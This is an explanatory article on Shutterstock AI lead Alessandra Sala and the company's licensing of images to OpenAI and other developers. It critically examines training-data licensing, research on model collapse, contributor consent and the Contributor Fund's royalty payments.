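# Alessandra Sala on responsible generative AI at Shutterstock

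## Who is Alessandra Sala, and how did Shutterstock come to work with OpenAI?

Alessandra Sala leads artificial intelligence and data science at Shutterstock, a New York company that licenses photographs, video, music and 3D models. She argues that anyone who builds an image generator should license the pictures it is trained on and pay the artists who made them. She also wants sellers to check the generated images and label them as machine-made.

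Sala joined Shutterstock around 2020. Before that, she was head of analytics research at Nokia Bell Labs and contributed to Nokia's advisory board on AI ethics, according to *Ms. Alessandra Sala*, a biography from UNITAR, the United Nations' training institute. She is also global president of Women in AI, a nonprofit with a community in 171 countries, and chairs the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Collaboration, in which several international standards bodies work on a common response to deepfakes. She has co-chaired UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI, which started with 17 experts, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform to Advance Gender Equality*. In August 2026, TIME put her on its TIME100 AI list of influential people in the field. Shutterstock's announcement, *Dr. Alessandra Sala Named to the 2026 TIME100 AI List* (2026), gives her title as Senior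 Director of AI and Data Science.

Sala works for the company whose practice she recommends, and that company sells training data. If AI developers come to believe that they must use only licensed pictures, Shutterstock gains customers. Her arguments may still be right, but she has an interest in the views she gives in interviews. It also helps to distinguish her statements from her employer's. The two press releases that announced the big OpenAI deals don't mention her; they quote Shutterstock's chief executive, Paul Hennessy, and OpenAI's managers.

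### What a stock marketplace sells

A photographer uploads a picture to a stock marketplace such as Shutterstock, with a title and keywords, and the company reviews it. A magazine or advertising agency that finds the picture through a search can pay for a licence to publish it, and the photographer gets a share of the money. In *Ethically Sourced Creativity*, an October 2024 podcast episode from MIT Sloan Management Review, Sala said Shutterstock's library held 825 million items from 3 million contributors, built up over 20 years. She stressed that reviewers had checked the material for quality and for infringement of other people's rights.

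The keywords also proved useful for training image generators, which are programs that make a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train a model on a huge number of images paired with text. At first, the model links words to shapes no better than chance. Training adjusts its internal numbers with each example until it links them reliably. The model learns what "dentist" and "watercolour" tend to look like, so it can produce a watercolour of a dentist even if nobody ever uploaded one.

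Sala gave much the same explanation in an interview for Shutterstock's blog, saying that the systems match text to images and images to text, then recombine the concepts they have learned as the prompt directs. She concluded that the creativity lies with the person who thought up the prompt. When the company announced its plans for generated images in 2022, however, it described the images as "the cumulative effort of its contributing artists". Both views can be true, since the prompt-writer and the artists may all have contributed something, but only the company's view gives the artists a reason to expect payment.

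Training licences and publishing licences differ in more than price. A publishing licence gives one customer the right to show one picture. The photographer can in principle find it on the page, and a royalty can be calculated on each sale. A training licence gives a developer copies of a whole collection, captions included, to use in adjusting a model, and the public may never see any of those pictures. Because nobody can easily tell when a generator "used" a particular picture, the developer pays for the collection in bulk and somebody has to decide how to divide the fee. Unlike a magazine that licenses a photograph, an AI developer also gains the ability to make more photographs, which matters more to working photographers.

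### The partnership with OpenAI

Shutterstock began licensing material to OpenAI, the developer of the DALL-E image generators, in 2021. On 25 October 2022, it announced that it would build DALL-E into its website, so that customers could type a description and receive a new image instead of searching for an existing one (Shutterstock, 2022). In the same release, it promised a fund to compensate contributors.

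In Shutterstock's press release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the data OpenAI had licensed from Shutterstock "was critical to the training of DALL-E". His statement is the best public evidence that the licensed pictures mattered to the model. But he was complimenting a business partner, and he gave no figure for how much of the training data had come from Shutterstock.

The generator went live in early 2023. On 11 July Shutterstock (2023) announced a new six-year agreement, which Hennessy called a "renewal and significant expansion" of the earlier one. OpenAI received a licence to train on Shutterstock's image, video and music libraries and their metadata (the titles, keywords and descriptions used to teach a model what each item contains). Shutterstock received priority access to OpenAI's newest technology and continued use of DALL-E on its site. It also planned to add tools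 that would let customers alter any picture in the library, and to work with OpenAI on features for Giphy, the library of animated clips it had just bought. Neither company announced a price. Shutterstock was also working with Nvidia, Meta and LG, so the arrangement was not exclusive in practice.

The partnership's six-year term, counted from July 2023, runs to the middle of 2029. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced an end, a renewal or a change of terms. It is harder to tell how much the two companies still work together. In 2023 Shutterstock often named OpenAI among its partners, but its August 2026 release about Sala's TIME listing mentioned only "leading AI companies". OpenAI's model also no longer seems to be the only one on Shutterstock's website. In Today in Tech's *Is AI killing stock photography or saving It?*, a Computerworld interview from late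 2025, Sala described a service in which customers choose among several generators under one subscription.

At the end of 2025, Shutterstock had about $35.3 million of contracted work still to deliver over five years, mainly in its data business, and some data customers had the right to cancel, according to the annual report text at edgar.tools. That sum would have to include any large fixed fees from OpenAI for data not yet delivered. But it may well exclude data already delivered and contracts that the customer can cancel, so it is a limited guide to what OpenAI pays.

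Revenue from the part of Shutterstock's business that includes data licensing has since dropped sharply. Shutterstock (2026) reported $56.1 million for the second quarter, 16% less than a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $15.8 million, a fall of 76%, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. These figures also include other services, such as advertising and distribution work, so they don't show how much OpenAI spent.

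### Getty's refusal, and how far it differed

Getty Images, another of the largest picture libraries, banned the upload and sale of AI-generated images over copyright concerns in September 2022, a month before Shutterstock's announcement. AdExchanger's *Shutterstock Is Embracing* reports the ban in the introduction to an interview with Chris "Skip" Wilson, Shutterstock's vice president of brand marketing.

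The two firms differed less than it first appears. Wilson explained that Shutterstock would not sell an image either if it could not establish who held the rights, and that it had no way to track "all of those random AI images" that people might upload. By November 2023 the company did not let contributors add any AI-generated work to its core library. Both firms therefore rejected images that contributors had made with other companies' generators, for similar reasons. They disagreed about whether to run a generator themselves, at that time, with a developer who had paid for training data. Shutterstock did, and Wilson called it "a new line of business".

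Getty has since shifted its position, agreeing in June 2026 to let OpenAI show its pictures in ChatGPT, as Fielding (2026) reported in *OpenAI signs deal to show Getty's images in ChatGPT results*. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes this as a display agreement, in which a user asks a question and sees a Getty photograph. That makes it closer to the old publishing licence than to Shutterstock's deal. It was unclear at the time of the announcement whether OpenAI may also train on the photographs, according to 24matins' *OpenAI signe avec Getty Images* (2026). Getty and Shutterstock had meanwhile planned to merge, but Getty called off the $3.7 billion deal after a regulatory hurdle in Britain, as Ray (2026) reported in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*.

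### Adapt or resist

Sala told Today in Tech that Shutterstock already used AI for search and recommendations when she arrived, and that her team knew the research on image generation. She said she and her colleagues saw the first DALL-E, which OpenAI unveiled in January 2021, as a turning point, and that "resisting wasn't the right strategy". Asked whether people inside the company had disagreed, she said the debate "lasted years" and was still going on. She described it as a spectrum: how much to adapt, how deeply to build the technology into the marketplace, and how to do so safely.

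The dates fit that description. Shutterstock was licensing data to OpenAI the same year DALL-E appeared, so there was little time to argue about whether to deal with AI developers at all. If the debate lasted years, most of it must have taken place after the first contract and concerned how far to go. Sala's account is plausible, but it is one participant's memory, given some four years later, of a decision her employer had long since defended in public. She did not say who had argued for holding back or what they had feared.

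Michael Francello, Shutterstock's director of innovation, described the commercial side more bluntly in a May 2023 interview with Deloitte. He said the company had recognized early on that it could treat its library "as data" and supply it to developers of generative models. Many competitors had walked away from talks with AI developers, he said, though he named none of them. He presented Shutterstock's decision as a way to protect both the business and the artists. Sala also speaks of integrating the technology in a way that supports creativity, artists and the business model together. Neither has said much in public about what the company would do if those interests conflicted.

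### TRUST and the UNESCO recommendation

On 9 November Shutterstock (2023) gathered its commitments on AI into a framework called TRUST, after the initials of its five parts:

- Training: train models only on properly licensed data, and require AI partners to do the same.
- Royalties: pay artists fairly for the part their work plays, through the company's Contributor Fund.
- Uplift: promote pictures that represent the world as it is, and support under-represented creators.
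- Safeguards: control what the generator can produce, and protect customers from legal claims.
- Transparency: label AI-generated content and keep it distinct from human work.

In the release, Sala said that Shutterstock had "always trained on properly licensed data" and that TRUST put existing principles into a form other companies could follow. The company also dated its core commitments back two decades. Nobody was selling pictures to train image generators in 2003, so that can only be true of the general habit of clearing rights and paying royalties.

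A year later, on the MIT Sloan podcast, Sala gave the framework a different origin, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. By her own account, she was the only industry representative at UNESCO for the occasion and presided over the press conference that launched the document. Shutterstock, she said, "then translated those high-level principles into practical aspects", and TRUST was the result. The company had not mentioned UNESCO in its 2023 release. But in July 2023, four months before TRUST, Sala had told an audience in Geneva that Shutterstock audited its data for diversity and its models for bias. AI for Good's *Ensuring AI…doesn’t leave anyone behind* (2023) presents this as the company's way of applying the UNESCO principles.

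Three parts of TRUST have clear counterparts among the ten principles in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Safeguards corresponds to the principle on safety, and Uplift to the one on fairness and non-discrimination. Under transparency, UNESCO asks companies to tell users when they use AI to provide a product, which is close to what Shutterstock promises with its labels. The other two parts, licensed training data and royalties, are what set Shutterstock apart from its competitors, but they are less clearly grounded in the principles. The nearest passages are a call, under privacy, to collect and use data in ways consistent with international law, and some general language about sharing the benefits of AI. Deriving a duty to pay photographers from these passages takes some argument, which Sala did not supply on the podcast.

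The Recommendation is also voluntary. UNESCO addressed it to governments, which may apply it as they see fit, and offered it to companies as ethical guidance. Adopting its principles therefore creates no legal duty for a company. Sala's claim is best read as describing where the ideas came from. She cited no outside assessment of how fully Shutterstock had carried them out.

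## Why does Sala prefer licensed images to scraped ones?

Sala thinks developers should license the pictures they use to train image generators, from a collection such as Shutterstock's. Scraping, in which a program collects captioned pictures from the web, usually without asking their owners, costs less and brings in far more pictures. Besides fairness to artists, Sala has practical reasons for preferring licensing. She told MIT Sloan Management Review in 2024 that a reviewed library is cleaner than a scraped one, that models will keep needing new human work, and that ethical sourcing is good business.

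### Is a reviewed library cleaner?

Sala objects that nobody has looked through the scraped collections. She said they contain plagiarism, violence and bias, and the developers can't know how much. To convey the scale, she said that viewing 800 million pictures for one second each would take 44 years. It would take about 25 years without a break, or 44 years at nearly 14 hours a day, which may be what she meant.

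More awkwardly, 800 million is roughly the size of Shutterstock's own library, and she says every item in that library was reviewed. That is possible if enough people share the work. Shutterstock adds more than 200,000 images a day, according to a customer story from Runway, which makes video and image generators. At ten seconds per image, about 70 reviewers could check a day's additions in an eight-hour shift. At the same pace, one person would need more than 8,000 years of full-time work to check six billion scraped pictures.

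Large scraped collections can contain illegal images. LAION-5B is a public list of links to nearly six billion captioned web images, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse.

Scraped images can be filtered, though. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company trained that model on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, but first filtered out violent and sexual ones. Both filters and human reviewers make mistakes, so someone would have to check samples of licensed and filtered scraped images for the same faults to learn which collection is cleaner. Neither Sala nor Shutterstock seems to have published such a comparison.

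The licensed library has a firmer advantage on plagiarism. Software can often recognize a violent picture from its contents, but the contents rarely show who owns it. Shutterstock tells contributors in its FAQ on AI that they must be able to prove ownership of what they upload, so someone has at least claimed ownership of each item. A model trained on licensed pictures may still produce a near-copy of one. Sala said the company screens out near-duplicates before training, which should help because a model is more likely to memorize a picture that appears many times.

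Her argument is much weaker on bias. Reviewers judge pictures one at a time, but bias is usually a property of the whole collection. A reviewer should accept a photograph of a male surgeon, but if nine in ten surgeons in the library are men, a model will learn that surgeons are men. Stock libraries also have their own slant, because contributors tend to shoot what customers buy. Sala partly concedes this in PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Chief Says AI Needs Photographers to Survive*, where she says that popular imagery doesn't always reflect the full range of the world and its cultures. When Shutterstock launched its generator in January 2023, it acknowledged that biases "may be inherent in some of our datasets".

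Removing bad pictures can make an imbalance worse. OpenAI found that its filters removed a larger share of the pictures captioned "woman" than of those captioned "man", and it had to give the remaining pictures different weights to compensate.

Correcting a slant usually means adding pictures, which Shutterstock tries to do through its Create Fund. Shutterstock (2020) launched the fund in December 2020 with $300,000 in grants for under-represented artists, aiming to fill gaps in the library and widen its range of contributors. The first grants supported pictures of climate change, pictures that challenge the stigma around mental illness, and artists over 50. The winners could then license their work through the company.

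Shutterstock probably didn't design the fund with image generators in mind, since OpenAI had not yet unveiled DALL-E, but the company later listed it under Uplift in TRUST. The fund was small relative to the library, which already held more than 350 million images and was growing by hundreds of thousands a week. Without a count of who appeared in the library before and after the grants, it is hard to tell whether the grants changed what a model would learn from it.

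*CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, 2024) suggests that a good image model can be trained without billions of pictures. A developer who thinks billions are necessary might scrape even after accepting that licensed pictures are cleaner. The paper used pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work under certain conditions. A model trained on about 70 million of them, less than 3% of the size of LAION, performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 2 when people judged the results. Shutterstock's library has more than ten times as many pictures, so scale alone shouldn't rule out licensed training, at least for a model of 2022 quality. The result is less convenient for Shutterstock as a seller, because the CommonCanvas pictures were free to license.

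### Do models need new human pictures?

Even a clean library goes out of date, and Sala gives COVID as an example. She said that before the pandemic Shutterstock had no images of masks or protective equipment, and that without contributors it might never have acquired the enormous number it has now. Taken literally, that is hard to believe, since stock libraries have long sold pictures of surgeons, but they lacked pictures of everyday life in the pandemic, such as masked shoppers queuing two metres apart.

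If generators recombine concepts as Sala describes, a model trained on images of masks and supermarkets could have combined the two on request. But the customer would have had to know what to ask for, and a model trained without images of home test kits could only have approximated one from a description. Photographers could go out and record what had changed.

Sala connects this example to a different worry, model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose quality and variety. The problem with the masks arose because the model hadn't been updated to reflect a change in the world, but collapse could happen even without such a change.

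Sampling alone can eliminate rare subjects when one model is trained on another's pictures. Suppose one picture in a thousand in a collection shows a wheelchair user, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly produces 1,000 new pictures. There is a 37% chance that none of them will show one. If none does, a second model trained only on those pictures has no example to learn from, and later models trained on its output can't recover what it missed. Real models learn the proportions imperfectly, so each generation also adds its own errors. Rare subjects tend to disappear first, and then the common ones become more alike.

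The best-known experiment used text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model with 125 million parameters on a set of Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. In one version, they kept none of the original articles, and by the ninth generation the model produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails when given a passage about medieval building. Performance declined only slightly in another version, where they kept a random tenth of the original articles in every round.

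Sala said that models built on synthetic data "start to degenerate very fast". This fairly describes the version with no real data, but it is a poor description of the version that kept a tenth of the articles, which is closer to what a developer would do.

An experiment with image generators supports her position better. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Sina Alemohammad and colleagues also trained models in a loop. When each model learned only from earlier models' pictures, quality or variety fell. Adding the same fixed set of real pictures in each round only delayed the decline, but adding enough fresh real pictures prevented it. Sala told PetaPixel that models need a "constant influx" of new photographs, and the experiment is about the best experimental support for that view.

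Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the usual experiments throw away old data in every round, which developers have no reason to do. They compared replacing the data with letting it accumulate, so that each new model learned from the original data and all the synthetic data made since. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could work out the result exactly. If every round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so ten rounds give ten times the original error. If the data accumulates, the second batch is only half of the total, the third a third, and so on, and each batch's effect on the error shrinks with the square of its share. The error after *n* rounds is then the original error multiplied by

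1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are, so the error grows somewhat and then levels off. The team saw the same contrast in experiments with language models and with generators of molecules and faces.

Researchers were still arguing about this in 2025. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in a regression setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that researchers were using eight different definitions of collapse, and that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that don't match what developers do in practice. The two sides mostly agree about training on only synthetic data, but differ over how much harm it does when mixed with real data. That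 probably depends on which part of the data is synthetic. Gokaslan, for example, trained on real photographs with entirely machine-written captions and still matched Stable Diffusion 2.

Shutterstock needs reliable labels to keep AI-generated images out of later training sets. It refuses AI-generated uploads from contributors, but according to the 2024 version of its FAQ, it adds the images customers make with its own generator to the collection that others can license.

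Sala's argument supports new human photography, but it doesn't show that developers need a licence. A scraper can also collect new photographs of masked shoppers once somebody posts them. The argument supports licensing only if photographers will take fewer pictures when nobody pays them, which is plausible for professional stock photography but much less so for the snapshots people post for free.

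### Does ethical sourcing pay?

One of the podcast's hosts asked Sala whether an ethical company was competing at a disadvantage. She replied that the approach was "turning into a big advantage". PetaPixel cites a report that Shutterstock earned $104 million in 2023 from licensing deals with AI companies, and names Meta, Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI among Shutterstock's partners.

The growth continued for another year or so. Shutterstock (2025) reported $65.7 million from "Data, Distribution, and Services", the category that includes data licensing, for the third quarter of 2025. That was 40% more than a year earlier. The company had record revenue in 2025 as a whole, and Shutterstock (2026) gave this part of the business the credit. Then the trend reversed:

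| Revenue from Data, Distribution, and Services | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $39.7 million | $21.0 million |
| Second quarter | $67.2 million | $56.1 million |
| Third quarter | $65.7 million | $15.8 million |
| Three quarters together | $172.6 million | $92.9 million |

The first-quarter figure for 2026 comes from Shutterstock (2026) and the second-quarter one from the company's August results. The third is from secwatch.observer, which uses software to summarize company filings. It is consistent with Shutterstock's figure of $65.7 million for the same quarter of 2025, since a 76% fall from that gives $15.8 million.

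A single quarter's revenue is a poor guide because the company records revenue from a data deal when it delivers the metadata, so one large delivery can make one quarter's figure high and the next one's low. Revenue over three quarters is a better guide, and it fell 46%. That fall is harder to attribute to timing, although a few big contracts could still account for much of it. In April, Paul Hennessy, the chief executive at the time, spoke of a "robust pipeline" of data deals. The failed merger with Getty led to a $173.7 million write-down in the second quarter of 2026, but that charge doesn't affect the revenue figures.

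Even Shutterstock's good years are weak evidence that ethics gave it an advantage, because an AI company might pay Shutterstock for accurate captions, a wide range of subjects or fewer lawsuits. Sala also said that all of Shutterstock's competitors had since followed its example. If so, buyers who care about ethical sourcing can now get it elsewhere.

### What did Shutterstock's partners train on?

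Shutterstock also sells its customers images from its partners' models, and under TRUST those partners, too, must train only on properly licensed data. A year before TRUST, a Shutterstock spokesperson told New Scientist that the version of DALL-E on the company's site would learn solely from images licensed there, according to Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images*.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of DALL-E 2, which learned from hundreds of millions of images from the internet. Its successor was no different. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published a month before TRUST, describes the training images as coming from "a combination of publicly available and licensed sources". "Publicly available" normally means that anyone can view the pictures, whether or not the owners have agreed to their use in training.

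OpenAI could have trained a separate DALL-E for Shutterstock on licensed pictures alone, since the library was big enough, but neither company appears to have described such a model. Shutterstock's wording was also more cautious by April 2024, when it was telling contributors that its partners' technology "was trained using datasets licensed from Shutterstock". That would be true even if OpenAI had also used any number of scraped pictures. The spokesperson may have misunderstood the arrangement in 2022. Either way, the public evidence doesn't support the word "solely".

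Shutterstock has kept to the stricter standard at least once, in 2024, when it launched a 3D object generator built on Nvidia's Edify technology and trained only on Shutterstock's own content. So a partner can build a product this way when both companies want to.

Shutterstock has since widened its choice of models. In April 2026 Shutterstock (2026) launched a video generator with models from Google, Runway and others, and in July Shutterstock (2026) offered subscribers models from "OpenAI, Google, Runway and more". Neither announcement gives the models' versions or describes their training data.

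Runway has licensed data from Shutterstock since early 2024, and Shutterstock's image generator uses Runway's technology as one of its engines. Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on ‘thousands’ of YouTube videos* relays a report by 404 Media, a technology news site, which had obtained what it said were internal Runway spreadsheets. They suggested that Runway had trained its Gen-3 model without permission on pirated films and on videos from the YouTube channels of Disney, Netflix and others. This evidence is alleged and concerns only one model, which Shutterstock may not offer now. But if the report is right, Runway was scraping data at the same time as it was licensing it.

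Google confirmed to CNBC in 2025 that it trains AI models on a selection of YouTube videos. People who upload to YouTube accept terms that give the company broad rights over their work, so Google might call those videos licensed, though a film-maker who uploaded one in 2012 might disagree. TRUST doesn't define "properly licensed" closely enough to settle whether they qualify.

In June 2026 Shutterstock (2026) introduced Model Match, software that sends each prompt to the model it rates best for the task, so customers may not know which model made their picture. Shutterstock promises a commercial licence for the results and, for AI-generated content, legal protection backed by human review. These promises cover what customers may do with the finished image, so a customer who cares whether the model was trained only on licensed work would have to ask.

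## Did the artists agree, and how are they paid?

Shutterstock says photographers have already given it permission to license their work for AI training, under Section 1a of its contributor terms. The *Submitter Terms of Service* (2020), in force from February 2020 to September 2023, let the company use contributors' work for "any reasonable business purpose", including "to develop new features and products", and sublicense it to customers. Section 1a doesn't mention AI, but in a help article on data licensing, Shutterstock (2024) cites it as covering datasets, the collections it sells for training.

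Datasets were a new product, and "any reasonable business purpose" is a broad phrase. But Section 8a of the same terms promised a royalty for "each unique download", which fits a magazine buying one picture much better than a developer taking millions at once. A contributor who thinks Section 1a doesn't cover AI training may have to argue that in arbitration, which the terms require for many disputes, so there may never be a public ruling.

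Even if the company is right about the clause, this shows only that contributors had accepted terms allowing the sales. Whether they agreed in the ordinary sense depends on what they knew and whether they could refuse.

### Eighteen months without an opt-out

Shutterstock put datasets up for sale in July 2021 and says it posted information for contributors on its help pages at the time. Freethink reported in October 2022 that the artists whose pictures had gone to OpenAI the year before seemingly hadn't known. Both accounts may be true, since contributors would have seen the information only if they looked at the help pages.

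Any picture accepted for the marketplace becomes available for training unless the contributor opts out. Contributors have had this option since January 2023, but it covers only future datasets. Under Section 5c of the 2020 terms, licences that Shutterstock has already issued remain in force permanently, even if the contributor later removes the picture. In August 2024 the company split the opt-out into separate settings for photographs and videos. It leaves some of its most expensive material, such as its premium video and its Offset collection, out of all datasets.

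In November 2023 Shutterstock reported that only about 1% of contributors had opted out. The other 99% include people who never saw the setting, so the figure doesn't show that 99% approved. Many of the 3 million contributors probably uploaded a few pictures years ago and never came back. PhotographyTalk's *The Shutterstock FTC Settlement Is the Smaller Scandal. Contributors Got Burned First* (2026) complains that the company buried the control in its account settings, and suggests that some artists may fear retaliation if they use it, though it gives no example. It also treats the 1% figure as current, though it was two and a half years old by then.

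80 Level's *Artists Threaten to Leave TurboSquid Because of Plummeting Sales & Missing Payments* reports that many artists on TurboSquid, Shutterstock's marketplace for 3D models, accepted data licensing because they expected scrapers to take their models anyway and preferred to get some money first. This is a kind of agreement, but it reflects their expectations about scraping more than their opinion of Shutterstock's offer.

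Other contributors sent objections to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, during its review of the planned merger with Getty. One long-standing contributor, in a letter included in the CMA's *Contributor responses to the Interim Report* (2026), argued that artists had uploaded their work under terms that "predated the commercial exploitation of content for AI training". The contributor wanted an opt-in for single works or a whole portfolio, and publication of each deal's terms and revenue. Before Getty called off the merger, the CMA had set only one condition, the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026).

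An opt-in would produce much better evidence of consent. It would also shrink the collection that Shutterstock can sell, because most people ignore most emails, including people who wouldn't object. The company therefore has a commercial reason to treat silence as consent. Its terms probably gave it permission, but there is little evidence that the artists knew enough to agree to the sales before 2023.

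The people in the pictures have even less say, because the opt-out is in the photographer's account and a model who objects would have to persuade the photographer to use it. The labels sold with a photograph may include the models' age, gender and ethnicity, which Shutterstock takes from their release forms. These labels can help developers check how evenly a dataset represents people. Shutterstock says it never shares the full forms or anyone's identity, but a clear photograph of a face can identify someone without a name.

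### How the Contributor Fund works

When a developer buys a dataset, Shutterstock records which items went into it. It sets aside about 20% of what the developer pays and divides that sum by volume, so each contributor receives:

20% × contract value × (contributor's items ÷ all items in the dataset)

If the contract is worth $1 million and the dataset holds 50 million items, the contributors share $200,000, or 0.4 cents an item. Somebody with 1,000 images in the dataset gets $4.

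For ordinary sales, a contributor's rate ranges from 15% to 40%, depending on how many images they have licensed that year, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Unveiled a New Royalty Structure, and Photographers are Furious* (2020). The fund's 20% is higher than an occasional seller's rate and half of a top seller's. But the rate matters less than the number of items the money is divided among. Even at 40%, the contributor in the example would get $8.

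Contributors also earn a share when a customer downloads an image made with the generator on Shutterstock's site. The company again divides the money based on how many training images each person supplied. It didn't specify the percentage at launch, according to *An Image Generator That Pays Artists*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Customers could create six images a day for free and paid only to download them, so an image that nobody downloaded earned the artists nothing.

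Shutterstock puts both kinds of earnings into one pool and pays it out from time to time. Each contributor sees a single amount in a column headed "Contributor Fund". They can't tell which developer bought their work, what it paid, how many of their pictures it took or how much of the money came from generated images. The company says these sales don't appear in the download history because it curates datasets by hand and doesn't sell them through the website. But it also says it has a database of every item in every dataset, so it could presumably give contributors a breakdown.

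### Who should get the money?

Sala told MIT Sloan Management Review that Shutterstock at first put money aside for contributors without knowing how to distribute it. She compared three methods. Shutterstock pays more to people who supplied more items. A company could instead pay more to those whose pictures resemble the generated image, or to those whose pictures sell best on the marketplace.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three contributors share $1,000. A is the only one with photos of cups and has supplied 10,000 similar ones. B has supplied 100 best-sellers, and C has supplied 1,000 photos of a culture that few people photograph. Customers have downloaded A's photos 2,000 times, B's 7,900 times and C's 100 times.

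| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | $901 | $9 | $90 |
| Similarity, for a generated cup | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Popularity | $200 | $790 | $10 |
| Volume, after cutting A to 1,000 distinct photos | $476 | $48 | $476 |

Sala rejects paying artists by popularity because it would make the rich richer and neglect subjects that are valuable but seldom sell, as C's $10 illustrates. She also rejects paying by similarity. She argues that a model can only recognize a cup if it has learned about everything else as well, so the swimming pictures also helped it generate the cup.

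Sam Ransbotham, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that he could flood the library with ugly pictures of cups and collect most of the money. Sala conceded that this was "exactly the issue" with volume, and answered that the company screens for near-duplicates. In the invented case, that screening raises C's payment from $90 to $476.

This deals with copies, but it doesn't stop a contributor from uploading 10,000 photos of different ugly cups. In June 2023, Shutterstock began accepting some pictures for data licensing alone, including ones it wouldn't take for the marketplace. That may have made mass uploading easier, because contributors no longer have to produce pictures a magazine might want.

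Sala's own example is also an argument against paying by the number of pictures. "If we have 200 million strawberries," she asked, how many does the model really need? Presumably far fewer, so the model learns much less from the last strawberry than from the first. But if both get into a dataset, both earn the same amount when payment is by volume. Her argument that every picture helps is a good reason to pay everyone something, but not to pay everyone the same amount per picture.

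AIhub's *Is there a way to pay content creators whose work is used* (2023) said there was no meaningful way to trace a clear link between a training image and an output. Researchers have since tried to estimate how much individual training images influence an output. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues took a generated picture and adjusted the model to "forget" it. They then looked for the training images that the model had become worse at handling, on the theory that these had contributed most. To check, they retrained models from scratch without those images and tested whether the new models could still produce the picture.

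Work of this kind weakens Sala's technical objection, because it suggests that some training images matter much more than others to a particular output. But it doesn't yet show how to pay contributors, because picking out the most influential images is easier than dividing a fee among hundreds of millions, most of which have an effect too small to measure. It also doesn't help much with a dataset sale, where the developer pays before anyone has generated a picture.

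Sala expected the methods to change. She said Shutterstock was considering ones that put quality first, meaning pictures that are attractive, diverse, unique and safe. That would probably suit C, but somebody would have to score the pictures and explain low scores to contributors. The company's help article, last updated in October 2024, still describes payment by volume.

### What contributors have received

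Critics often say that Shutterstock pays $0.0078 an image for AI training. That figure is the mean from stock photographer Robert Kneschke's survey of 58 others about the fund's May 2023 payout, as reported in PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million From its AI Contributor*. The median was $0.0069 an image. The median portfolio had 2,112 images, so a typical participant received about $15.

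PhotographyTalk presents the $0.0078 as contributors' pay for the big OpenAI deal. But Shutterstock and OpenAI announced that deal in July 2023, two months after the payout. The figure also covers a single payout from a pool of many sales, so it isn't the price of licensing an image to OpenAI or anyone else.

Kneschke multiplied the median by the 615 million images in the library and estimated that Shutterstock had paid out $4.24 million. The estimate is shaky because a median can't be scaled up to a total, the photographers who answered him may not be typical, and some pictures may not have been in any dataset. One participant with 1,480 images received $0.0378 for each, more than five times the median, which suggests that developers bought some portfolios much more heavily than others. Shutterstock had not confirmed the numbers when PetaPixel published them. Still, $4.24 million at a 20%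 rate implies about $21 million of sales, which is believable for a company that reportedly earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023.

More recent figures come mostly from Alex, a photographer in Lisbon who publishes his accounts. He received $116 from the Contributor Fund in 2024, according to Brutally Honest Microstock's *2024 Year End Review* (2025). That is 0.8 cents for each of his 12,561 images and 2,363 video clips. He earned $1,463 from ordinary sales on Shutterstock, more than twelve times as much.

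Alex's payments look low even by the fund's formula. If contributors received 20% of that $104 million, they would have shared about $21 million, or at least 2.5 cents for every item in the library. Alex's AI income from all agencies in 2023 was $125, so he can't have received more than $241 from the fund over two years, or about 1.6 cents a file. There could be a harmless explanation. Developers may have wanted other people's pictures, some of the money may have arrived later, or the $104 million may include sales that the fund doesn't cover. Alex sees only a pooled amount, so he can't find out the reason.

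Artists may be paid late. In 2022 Shutterstock said it would pay every six months, but its 2024 help article says only "periodically". TurboSquid tells its 3D artists to expect a payment every three to six months, but 80 Level reported in mid-2026 that these artists had received nothing since November 2024, although Shutterstock had promised a payment for the second quarter of 2026. 80 Level's report doesn't cover photographers. Alex's AI income from all agencies was $933 in 2025, about a tenth of his total, but Brutally Honest Microstock's *2025 Year End Review* (2026) doesn't say how much of it came from Shutterstock.

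### Do Adobe and Getty pay better?

Adobe trains its generator, Firefly, on pictures from its stock library and pays contributors a yearly bonus. It calculates the bonus from the files it considered for training and the number of licences they sold over the same twelve months (Adobe, 2026). The bonus reached its fourth year in September 2026, but it is discretionary and Adobe doesn't promise another. Shutterstock does better on consent than Adobe, which offers no opt-out. The contributor who wrote to the CMA was wrong to praise Adobe for asking artists to opt in.

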